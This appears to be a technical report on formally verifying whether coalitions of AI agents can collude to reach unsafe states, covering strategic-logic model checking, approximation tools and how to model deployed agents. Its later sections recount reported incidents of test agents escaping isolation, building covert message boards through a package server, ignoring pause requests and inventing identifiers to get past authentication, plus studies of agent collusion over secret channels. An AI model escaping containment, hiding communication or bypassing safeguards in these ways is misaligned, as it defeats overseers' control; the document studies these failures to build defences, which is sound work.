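| R and O need to exchange messages | ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F unsafe ∧ ¬⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩(quiet U unsafe) | as above | as above |
| R can tell O a secret | ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F correct | as above | as above |
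| A succeeds and monitor M never knows | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(F breached ∧ G ¬K_M breached) | ranked coalitions, if M does not know the plan | non-elementary in the number of ranks, with a further exponential for M's knowledge |
| A succeeds before M knows of the attack | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩((¬K_M attack) U unsafe) | every finite model, if A pools its observations | a further exponential for each level of nesting |
| Help once, without lasting power | ⟨⟨P, Adv⟩⟩F(helped ∧ ¬⟨⟨Adv⟩⟩F alone) | programs without information forks for either coalition | doubly exponential in the size of the program |
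| An equilibrium leads to the unsafe state | ⟨·all agents·⟩(F unsafe ∧ no agent gains by deviating) | models in which all agents are ranked by what they see | non-elementary |
| Public outputs depend only on public inputs | observational determinism | every finite model | polynomial |
| Public behaviour is compatible with every secret | generalized noninterference | every finite model | exponential |
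| A succeeds with probability at least p, for p between 0 and 1 | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^{≥p} F unsafe | undecidable in general, even for one agent | none |

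## Limited memory, approximations and what tools can compute

No exact algorithm is available when colluders remember everything and are neither ranked nor covered by a broadcast rule. Practical tools therefore analyse colluders who are weaker than the real ones because their memory is limited, or stronger because they can see or share more, as in the perfect-information and pooled checks. A certificate must not rest on underestimating colluders or overestimating defenders, so limiting memory is safe only for defenders.

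### What a memoryless search misses

An agent with memory can ignore what it remembers, so any attack found by a search over memoryless strategies is also available to agents with memory. If the search finds no attack, agents with memory may still have one.

Suppose that in the gate with a channel, R's message vanishes from O's screen after one round, before the buttons become live. A memoryless O must then guess, like the guesser in the shell game, so a search over memoryless strategies finds no way for R and O to force the gate open. But if O remembers one earlier observation, it can press the number it saw in the previous round, and the gate always opens.

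### Moving memory into the state

An agent has *n-bounded recall* if it can base its actions only on its last n observations. In *Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues (2022) reduce this case to the memoryless one by building a larger model whose states are sequences of up to n states of the original. A memoryless strategy on the larger model is equivalent to a strategy with n-bounded recall on the original, so the verdict is exact for agents with n-bounded recall. The five-state gate has up to 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences of length ten, though few of them can occur.

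A modeller can also give each agent k bits of memory that only that agent can read and that it may rewrite whenever it acts. A memoryless strategy then determines both the agent's next action and the new values of those bits. This multiplies the number of states by 2ᵏ for each agent.

With either encoding, "no strategy exists" is a certificate if the agents' memory is as limited as the model assumes. An agent can exceed that limit if it can store information somewhere the model leaves out, such as a file. Resetting the system and all agents after n rounds enforces a memory window of n observations.

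Some strategies that use a finite set of memory states can't be carried out by an agent that remembers only a fixed window of recent observations. Belardinelli and colleagues describe one that needs only three memory states but depends forever on which of two states the agent once saw. For colluders trying to reach an unsafe state, a long enough window is sufficient, because every successful attack finishes within a bounded number of steps and the window can cover them all.

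The type of limited memory can matter for defenders. Suppose a guard sees a secret bit for one round, and E later demands the bit at a time E chooses. A wrong answer causes a disaster. A guard that can store one bit can always prevent the disaster, but a guard that remembers only its last n observations cannot guarantee this, because E can wait until the bit is no longer among them.

For any fixed window, checking ATL is Δ₂ᴾ-complete in the number of states, as it is for memoryless agents. Belardinelli and colleagues also state that the problem takes exponential time when the window's length is part of the input. They count the time needed to build the larger model but not the time needed to search it for a strategy, so checking may take longer than they state.

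### Adding "unknown" as an answer

Belardinelli and colleagues make bounded recall informative about agents with perfect recall by changing what counts as a "no". For the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe and a window of n, their semantics gives one of three values:

- *True*: A has a strategy with this window that forces the unsafe state.
- *False*: the agents outside A have a strategy with this window that keeps the system safe.
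- *Unknown*: neither side has one.

More memory never removes a strategy, so a "true" or "false" answer remains correct for every longer window and for perfect recall. A verifier can therefore increase n from 1 until it gets a definite answer.

For E and R at the gate, the answer is "false" at n = 1, because O can choose never to press. When R's message vanishes after a round, the answer for R and O is "unknown" at n = 1 and "true" at n = 2. In the gate without a channel, R and O cannot force the gate open and E cannot keep it shut, so the answer is "unknown" for every n and the procedure never stops.

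A "false" result means that the unsafe state is preventable even against a coalition A that sees everything, so the perfect-information check would also have certified that A cannot force it. Bounded recall is useful for finding real attacks and real defences.

The paper's implementation extends MCMAS, an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems. One test is a shell game in which the guesser must wait several rounds after the ball disappears. In the other, a coercer wants to punish voters unless they prove that they voted for candidate 1, and must remember the proof until it decides whether to punish them. The table shows the results of checking whether the guesser and the coercer can succeed, with a time limit of one hour.

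| Model | Window | Sequences that can occur | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 shells, 20 waiting rounds | 17 | 7,221 | unknown | 97 s |
| 20 shells, 20 waiting rounds | 21 | 8,821 | true | 73 s |
| 30 shells, 24 waiting rounds | 17 | 16,051 | unknown | 528 s |
| 30 shells, 24 waiting rounds | 21 | not reported | none | over an hour |
| 2 voters, 8 waiting rounds | 9 | 397 | true | 463 s |
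| 2 voters, 8 waiting rounds | 11 | 445 | true | 3,130 s |
| 3 voters, 8 waiting rounds | 5 | 1,625 | unknown | 797 s |
| 3 voters, 8 waiting rounds | 7 | 1,817 | none | over an hour |

The paper's conclusion mentions more than 10⁸⁵ histories, but almost none of these can occur. The largest model the tool solved had about 23,000 sequences that can occur. The voting results also show that size doesn't reliably predict difficulty, since adding a third voter made the problem too hard for the tool even though the model had fewer than 2,000 sequences.

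### Merging states or removing them

Other methods keep perfect recall and simplify what the agents see. Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone published one in 2023 that merges states which look alike into a single abstract state. The abstract model's "must" transitions underestimate what the coalition can do, so a "yes" based on them is reliable, while its "may" transitions overestimate it, so a "no" based on them is reliable. If the answer is "unknown", the method can split some merged states and try again.

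Catta, Ferrando and Malvone (2025), in *Reasoning about Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall*, leave the states as they are but remove some of them:

1. Check each coalition operator with memoryless strategies, and label the states where it holds.
2. Whenever a coalition member cannot tell two states apart, remove one of them. Repeat until the members can tell all remaining states apart. Different choices give different sub-models.
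3. Solve each sub-model twice with the algorithm for perfect information, once counting any play that leaves the sub-model as a failure for the coalition and once counting it as a success.
4. Add the results to the original model as labels. Replace any coalition operators that remain with "on every run" to look for a "yes", and with "on some run" to look for a "no".
5. If the answer is still unknown, monitor the running system.

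Each coalition member can tell apart any two states of a sub-model, so the members can follow a strategy that the perfect-information algorithm finds there. If the strategy wins even when leaving the sub-model counts as failure, it also wins in the full model. If the coalition cannot win from the start even when leaving counts as success, it cannot win in the full model either.

In the gate without a channel, O cannot tell q0 from q1, so there are two sub-models. One omits q1, and the play leaves it if E picks 1. In this sub-model, R and O can force the gate open by pressing 0 at q0 if leaving counts as success, but they cannot force it open if leaving counts as failure. The other sub-model gives the same result with the buttons swapped. Step 4 does not help because the gate opens on some runs and not on others, so the answer is "unknown".

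For an unnested safety formula, a sound "no" from this procedure again adds nothing to the perfect-information check on the whole model, because that check gives the coalition no more power than step 3 does. The procedure is more useful for finding attacks and for checking nested formulas.

Step 1 can produce false certificates. As the paper describes it, step 1 also covers operators of the form "A cannot force", which are easier to satisfy when A has no memory. The step would accept "R and O cannot force the gate open" for the gate where the message vanishes. A verifier should therefore use step 1 only to confirm what a coalition can do.

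### What a runtime monitor can establish

The monitor in step 5 ignores the remaining coalition operators and checks only the temporal goal. It reports "true" once every possible continuation of the current run meets the goal, "false" once none does, and "unknown" until then.

Catta and colleagues prove that if the monitor sees the gate open, all agents together can open it, so the open gate is reachable. If the gate locks instead, this proves only that its opening is not inevitable. Neither result establishes what R and O can force. Monitoring may still be worthwhile because it detects actual breaches, but a long run without one does not certify safety.

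### How the approximations performed

Catta and colleagues tested their tool on a Mars rover that must have a component checked, drive to a rock, photograph it and return. The rover needs memory because it passes through the same state before and after taking the photo, and must act differently each time. The tool determined whether three formulas held on the basic 11-state model in under a second. A version with 300 states took about ten minutes.

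Another test used 10,000 random models of 10 to 50 states for each of several levels of imperfect information. The sub-model method gave a definite answer for almost 80% of them. This rate barely changed with how much the agents could see, which suggests that many of the answers did not depend on hidden information.

The paper compares all three approaches, with a time limit of two hours:

| Question | Bounded recall | Merging states | Removing states |
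|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' joint goal, 2 voters, 6 waiting rounds | no, 3 s | no, 135 s | no, 3,294 s |
| Voters' joint goal, 2 voters, 10 waiting rounds | out of time | no, 144 s | no, 4,264 s |
| Can the rover complete its mission alone? | unknown at n = 1, out of time at n = 2 | no, 2.0 s | no, 1.0 s |
| Can the rover and its mechanic get the wheels checked? | yes, 0.03 s | unknown, 4.8 s | yes, 0.4 s |

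No method was best throughout, and the definite answers never conflicted. A verifier can therefore run all three and use whichever answer arrives first.

For the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe and agents with perfect recall, the possible verdicts have these meanings:

| Method | "A can force it" | "A cannot force it" |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless or bounded-recall search | a real attack | no attack with that much memory |
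| Three-valued bounded recall | a real attack | a certificate, and the others can prevent it |
| Merging states | a real attack | a certificate |
| Removing states, with step 1 restricted | a real attack | a certificate, which the perfect-information check also gives |
| Runtime monitor | the unsafe state is reachable | the unsafe state is not inevitable |
| Perfect-information or pooled check | inconclusive | a certificate |

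An "unknown" from any of these methods proves nothing about the system.

### The cost of compact descriptions

*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking memoryless ATL is Pᴺᴱˣᴾ-complete, instead of Δ₂ᴾ-complete, for the short programs that tools such as MCMAS read. Both classes contain problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle, which answers NEXP questions for Pᴺᴱˣᴾ and NP questions for Δ₂ᴾ.

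Huang, Chen and Su earlier claimed that the problem was NEXP-complete. He and colleagues find errors in both halves of that proof. To show that the problem was at least that hard, the proof used a formula about the next step only. Under the objective semantics, checking such formulas takes only polynomial memory, because only the action in the current state matters. To show that the problem was no harder, the proof relied on a computation that alternates between "some choice works" and "every choice works", which can exceed NEXP.

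The correction matters mainly for nested formulas, since the new proof nests many coalition operators. Checking ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe alone, under the objective semantics, takes a single NEXP query that asks whether some table of actions, with one row per observation, always leads to the unsafe state. To certify safety, the verifier has to show that no such table does.

Suppose ten agents each have a few private bits, and three of them may collude. Each colluder sees only its own bits and always has two available actions. In the last two columns, each colluder has a window of two observations.

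| Private bits per agent | States | Memoryless joint strategies | Pairs of states | Joint strategies with a window of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | about 1 million | 262,144 |
| 2 | about 1 million | 4,096 | about 10¹² | about 10¹⁸ |
| 3 | about 1 billion | about 17 million | about 10¹⁸ | about 10⁶⁵ |
| 4 | about 10¹² | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | about 10²⁴ | about 4 × 10²⁴⁵ |

Shared information further increases the number of possible strategies. An agent with three private bits that also reads a ten-bit message board can make 8,192 different observations and has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ memoryless strategies on its own.

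### What current tools can handle

MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which can represent billions of states compactly if they follow a regular pattern. But according to Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, MCMAS still goes through the uniform strategies one by one. They note that there are usually far more strategies than states, and that most other approaches also try every strategy in the worst case.

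STV, another tool for memoryless strategies, reduces the search by comparing partial strategies. If two start from the same states and one can lead only to some of the states the other can reach, STV gives priority to the narrower one. Jamroga and Kurpiewski instead start from a winning strategy for agents that see everything, then gradually remove conflicts, where the strategy prescribes different actions in states that look the same to an agent. In models where agents confuse only a few states at a time, this found winning strategies that the other methods missed. If some conflicts remain at the end, the agents cannot follow the resulting plan exactly, and a better one may or may not exist.

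These searches are good at finding attacks. *STV+Reductions* (2023) describes a version of STV that shrinks models before checking them. Its listed uses also include proving that an intruder cannot compromise a system. Because the tool considers only memoryless strategies, such a proof covers only intruders whose whole memory is part of the model. The paper says that the number of states "prevents verification of anything but toy models" and gives voting procedures as its main example.

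Replacing part of the system with a simpler module also limits the number of states. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) does this for a coercer in an election, using a module that leaves open how the coercer reacts to all voters but one. Because the coercer is outside the coalition here, a "yes" is reliable despite this extra freedom, but a "no" does not certify that the voter lacks the ability. The experiments ran on a server with 991 GB of memory. *STV+AGR* (2022), a tool built on the same idea, reports results for a coalition of one voter.

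Some much larger models can be checked. *ATL*AS* (2025) took under an hour and a half to check whether a coalition can drive a counter to its maximum in a model with over three million states. The three-voter election on which bounded recall failed was more than a thousand times smaller, so results on one benchmark are weak evidence about another.

*VITAMIN* (2024) presents a framework that examines the model and the formula, then selects its most efficient method for that combination. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) reports that the framework supports 12 logics, but still calls it a prototype. Such a framework could test whether a coalition is ranked or receives all outside information by broadcast, and use an approximation only when neither is true.

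## What a model must capture about deployed AI agents

Every method described so far checks a model. The result applies to a real deployment only if the model includes everything the deployment can do. For unreachability, this condition is enough. If every run of the deployment corresponds to a run of the model, and the same states count as unsafe in both, then a model with no unsafe run means the deployment has none either.

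Unforceability needs a more careful condition, because a model can miss an attack if it gives outsiders options they don't really have. For every joint strategy that coalition A could follow in the deployment, the model must contain a matching uniform strategy, one that allows only runs corresponding to runs of the deployment strategy. If the deployment strategy always reaches the unsafe state, the matching strategy does too. Therefore, if A has no attack in the model, it has none in the deployment.

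Nobody can compare all the strategies one by one. A modeller instead compares what agents can do, see and remember, and errs on the safe side when unsure. The safe side depends on the claim:

| Claim | Safe to overestimate | Safe to underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| The unsafe state is unreachable | what any agent can do | nothing that agents can do (what they see and remember makes no difference) |
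| A cannot force it | what members of A can do, see and remember | what outsiders can do |
| The agents outside A can prevent it | what members of A can do | what the defenders can do, see and remember |

### Describing the interface and leaving the network free

An agent built on a language model consists of a neural network that produces text and ordinary software that turns some of that text into tool calls and returns the results. The software can enforce a rule such as "this agent may read the inbox but not send mail". Prompts and training can make a behaviour less likely, but they cannot rule it out.

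A model should therefore list every action the software permits and allow the network to take any of them. This overestimates what colluders can do, which errs on the side of safety. The certificate also remains valid if the developer retrains the network or a hostile web page manipulates it. AgentVerify, a system for checking agents against temporal-logic formulas, works this way. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), it treats the language model as a component that may give any answer, inside a finite-state machine defined by the software that coordinates the agents.

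Agents outside the coalition need different treatment from those inside it. Suppose an outside help-desk agent gives a password to anyone who asks politely. If the model leaves that agent's network unrestricted, the agent can also refuse, so the colluders appear unable to force it to hand over the password. The cautious choice is to count every language-model agent as a possible colluder, which leaves only people and ordinary programs as outsiders.

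### Two boundaries that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how. The test machines had no internet access, but agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server that was online. Agents used the server as a message board by writing files to it that other agents could read. They also exploited a flaw to make the server send web requests for them. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the server in early July, before it understood the board's significance. By 8 July, agents had created a new one by encoding messages in directory names.

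METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, examined the new board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, although OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. They conclude that the agents reached milestones that probably none of them would have reached alone.

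A model of the intended design would have given each agent the action "install a package", with no channel to other agents and no route to the internet. In that model, no coalition can reach another company's servers, and a model checker would correctly certify this. The pooled check would have allowed for the message board, because it covers hidden channels between colluders. Its result would still have been wrong for the deployment, because the model had no action for sending a web request through the server.

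Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, test environments run by another company, and had entered the systems of three organisations. GovTech reports that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. A formal model based on the agents' instructions would have wrongly ruled out internet access.

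Both companies were deliberately testing hacking ability, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use look for ways out. But a certificate does not depend on that frequency, because a single action missing from the model can invalidate it. The incidents may also have legal consequences. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies.

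### What agents can do, see and remember

A modeller should derive the *actions* from permissions, because tool descriptions cover only the intended use. An agent that may run code can read every file and open every connection that its environment permits. It can also put anything into a tool call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a test on simulated customer-service tasks in which agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication after a safeguard had blocked them. A model that lets agents submit only identifiers they have legitimately received would leave out this behaviour.

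Undiscovered software flaws are harder to include. One cautious approach is to assume that an agent can make any service it reaches do anything that service has the power to do. Under this assumption, the agents could reach the internet through Artifactory. The assumption also produces many false alarms, which the modeller can remove only with good evidence about how the services behave.

*Observations* include prompts, tool results and shared files, but also error messages, response times and directory listings. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the OpenAI test first noticed each other through file paths in the package server's cache. If it is unclear whether a colluder can see something, the model should assume it can. Tool results can contain text that an attacker wrote. An unrestricted network already covers any effect this text has on the agent's choices, but an attacker who gives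 colluders useful information must count as a member of the coalition.

An agent's *memory* includes its context window, the limited amount of text its network can process at once, and any notes it saves in files, databases and logs. A model that assumes colluding agents have perfect recall already accounts for all of these, whereas a model with bounded recall has to list them. Any store that one agent can write to and another can read is also a communication channel. OpenAI reports that unauthorised communication often began when an agent left itself a note in an external system and other agents found it.

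Training can also carry information from one run to the next. The semantics already allows for a shared code that copies of a network have learned, because colluders may agree on any convention before play begins. But if a network has memorised a password, the model must include that knowledge in the initial state.

### Agents that start during a run

A game structure has a fixed set of agents, but an orchestrating agent may create new ones while it works. If the software enforces a maximum number of agents, the modeller can include that many slots, each inactive until the orchestrating agent fills it with a new agent. The slots should belong to the orchestrating agent's coalition. Without an enforced maximum, no finite number of slots is sure to be enough.

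Deciding which runs belong in the same model is just as important. All runs that share a writable service belong together, even if they have different tasks or start on different days. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work independently. A separate model of each run would contain only one agent, so it could not represent collusion.

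Current tools cannot model tens of thousands of agents individually. A pooled player can represent them all, and the modeller can then merge agents that have the same permissions and see the same things. The model must still allow for everything the agents could do at the same time, such as overloading a server with requests.

### A refund service as a game structure

A company uses two language-model agents to handle refunds. Agent I reads the inbox, and agent P can request a payment. For each refund, a verification service S picks a six-digit code and sends it to customer C's phone. The customer approves the refund by emailing the code to the company. The payment software accepts one attempt per refund. It pays if the code is right and otherwise cancels the refund. A payment is unsafe if the customer had not released the code in an earlier round.

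| Agent | Possible actions | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| S | picks one of 1,000,000 codes in the first round | everything |
| C | waits, or releases the code | everything |
| I | waits | the code once C releases it, and the outcome |
| P | waits, or submits any code once | whether the refund is still open, and the outcome |

The model has 2,000,004 states: the start, two open states for each code (before and after its release), and three outcomes (paid with approval, paid without approval, and cancelled). The formula to certify is ¬⟨⟨I, P⟩⟩F unsafe.

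After the first round, a pooled player for I and P considers a million states possible, one for each code. If C never releases the code, waiting rules none of them out, and any submission is wrong in 999,999 of them. The pooled player therefore cannot force an unsafe payment, so I and P cannot either, regardless of any hidden channels between them. The perfect-information check is inconclusive because a player that sees the whole state knows the code.

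The certificate rests on one assumption: *no money moves without the code, and the agents can neither observe nor predict the code before the customer releases it.* The assumption can fail in several ways:

- S writes its codes to a log file that P can read by running code. The model lacks an observation, and P can force an unsafe payment in the second round.
- S derives each code from the time of day. The model gives S a million options where it really has one, and P can calculate the code.
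- Developers left a test version of the payment software online that does not ask for a code. The model lacks an action.

Even if the assumption holds, P has a one in a million chance of guessing correctly on each refund. If the agents can open new requests themselves, a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one unsafe payment. An enforced limit on the number of requests would keep this risk small.

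The label "unsafe" needs as much care as the rest of the model. If agent I can also send email, it could pose as a bank and ask the customer, C, for the code. If C gives it, the payment counts as approved in the model. Relabeling such payments as unsafe would not change the verdict, because C can ignore the email, although many real customers would not. To expose the danger, the verifier would have to check whether the payment is reachable, or count C as a member of the coalition.

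### Evidence of collusion among language-model agents

The logic assumes that colluders have already found each other and agreed on a plan. Researchers have begun to test how well language-model agents can do this in practice.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents playing Liar's Bar, a bluffing game. In one condition, two of the players could use a secret communication channel. In the 31 games analysed, all of which involved use of the channel, the pair exchanged 1,869 messages, about 60 per game, ranging from 13 to 128. The researchers searched the messages for text patterns typical of collusion and found every type of collusive content they looked for in every game. The analysis covers only agents that had already taken up the channel, so it shows what they used it for but not how often agents accept such an offer.

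Agents may also collude without being instructed to. *Colosseum* (2026) tests teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate and communicate through a shared board that the researchers can read. It compares the degree of collusion specified in the prompts with the degree shown in the agents' behaviour, and counts collusion as unprompted if the prompts specify none but the behaviour shows some. The researchers measure behaviour by calculating how far results fall short of what was achievable and by using a separate judge to look for collusion.

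Agents can sometimes coordinate without secret channels. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) uses a fictitious engineering project and a game with artificial payoffs to examine how agents can identify willing partners and coordinate through public messages. These messages resemble the coded announcements in the muddy children puzzle, except that the agents have not agreed on a code beforehand.

The experiments use artificial settings, and none establishes how common collusion is in deployed systems. The OpenAI incident is stronger evidence that collusion can arise unintentionally and on a large scale. It also shows that real coalitions coordinate imperfectly. OpenAI reports that agents got in the way of each other's work and ignored requests to pause. A certificate that holds against perfectly coordinated colluders also holds against poorly coordinated ones.

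### Attempts to verify agent systems

Formal verification of language-model agents has so far made almost no use of ATL. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, only two verify systems of several agents, and neither uses ATL. One combines the robots in a factory into a single automaton and checks temporal formulas on it. The other is AgentVerify. Both can check whether a bad run exists, but not what a particular coalition can force. Dantas and colleagues later found 11 relevant studies missing from their collection, so they may have overlooked uses of ATL.

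The survey lists the undecidability of ATL as an obstacle and calls imperfect information with perfect recall "the realistic case for LLM agents". It leaves out the decidable classes and the pooled check that was enough to certify the refund service, but it mentions *ATL*AS* as a tool that could help close the gap.

Other projects check something more limited than strategic ability:

- AgentProof checks diagrams of single-agent workflows. Dantas and colleagues report that it handles diagrams with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but the whole workflow has to be fixed in advance.
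- VeriMAP has a planning agent write a test for each subtask, and repeats or replans the work if the result fails.
- *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* examines records of past runs for errors that occur when agents work at the same time.
- *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) checks individual messages while agents negotiate. It knows of no earlier work that applies strategic-logic model checking to whether such agents follow a negotiation protocol, and chooses lighter checks to keep delays short.

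These methods can catch many mistakes, but apart from AgentProof's results for fixed workflows, they do not show that every possible run is safe. None of them shows what several agents could achieve together.

### Proofs about the software around the agents

A model of enforced interfaces is accurate only if the software that enforces them works correctly. Proving such software correct used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

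According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified ways of running the libraries, with inputs below 64 megabytes. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. They also assume a model of the processor and operating system, so they apply to a real machine only if its processor and operating system behave as the model assumes.

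For the refund service, the useful theorem would be that the payment software never pays without the right code. A proof that the software never crashes does not establish this. A similar proof for a package server would not have ruled out the flaw that gave OpenAI's agents internet access, since the server can fetch the wrong web address without crashing. But the same techniques could make stronger theorems practical to prove, if someone states exactly what the software must never do. Each such theorem replaces an assumption about the agents' actions with a proved fact about the program.

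### The dispute over formal guarantees

Advocates of formal methods argue that AI is removing the methods' main disadvantage. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* holds that AI can automate proof construction, the hardest and slowest part of verification, so security might no longer depend on racing to fix one flaw after another. Willison (2025) reports that computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream programming, partly because AI-written code needs more rigorous checking.

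Rare failures support the advocates' case. Anthropic found its three incidents only by reviewing about 141,000 past test runs, and GovTech reports that neither the company nor the affected organisations had noticed them at the time. Testing a sample of runs can easily miss events this rare, whereas a proof covers every run that the model allows. Advocates also don't have to explain how a neural network works, because a proof about the interface holds whatever the network does.

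Sceptics reply that a valid proof can still concern the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues regard specification as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. At least 96% of the results had valid syntax, but GPT-4o captured the intended meaning in only 24.8% of cases and the best specially trained model in 34.2%. Newer models may do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the formula ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe is short enough to write by hand. The difficulty is then in defining "unsafe" and listing the actions. The refund service could fail in ways that the definition or the list omits, and no model checker would detect those failures.

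Another objection in the survey is that static methods need a finite workflow fixed in advance, while most agents plan as they go. An unrestricted network answers this in part, because the model then contains every plan the interface permits. But this creates a more serious problem when an agent can run arbitrary code and reach the internet, because almost every unsafe state is then reachable in an accurate model and there is little left to certify. Designers may get a certificate only by removing the abilities that made the agent useful.

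Some evidence suggests that blocking unsafe actions makes agents much less useful. In the customer-service test, a safeguard stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The test involved two open-weight models, and nobody has replicated the exact figures. The safeguard blocked individual actions without offering the agents another way to finish, so a better-designed interface might let them complete more tasks.

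A middle position is to verify selectively. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and protecting larger systems by other means as well. The software that checks a refund code could be far smaller. A designer could let agents plan, search and write freely, and verify only the software between them and the payment. This works if that software is the only route, which was not true of the package server.
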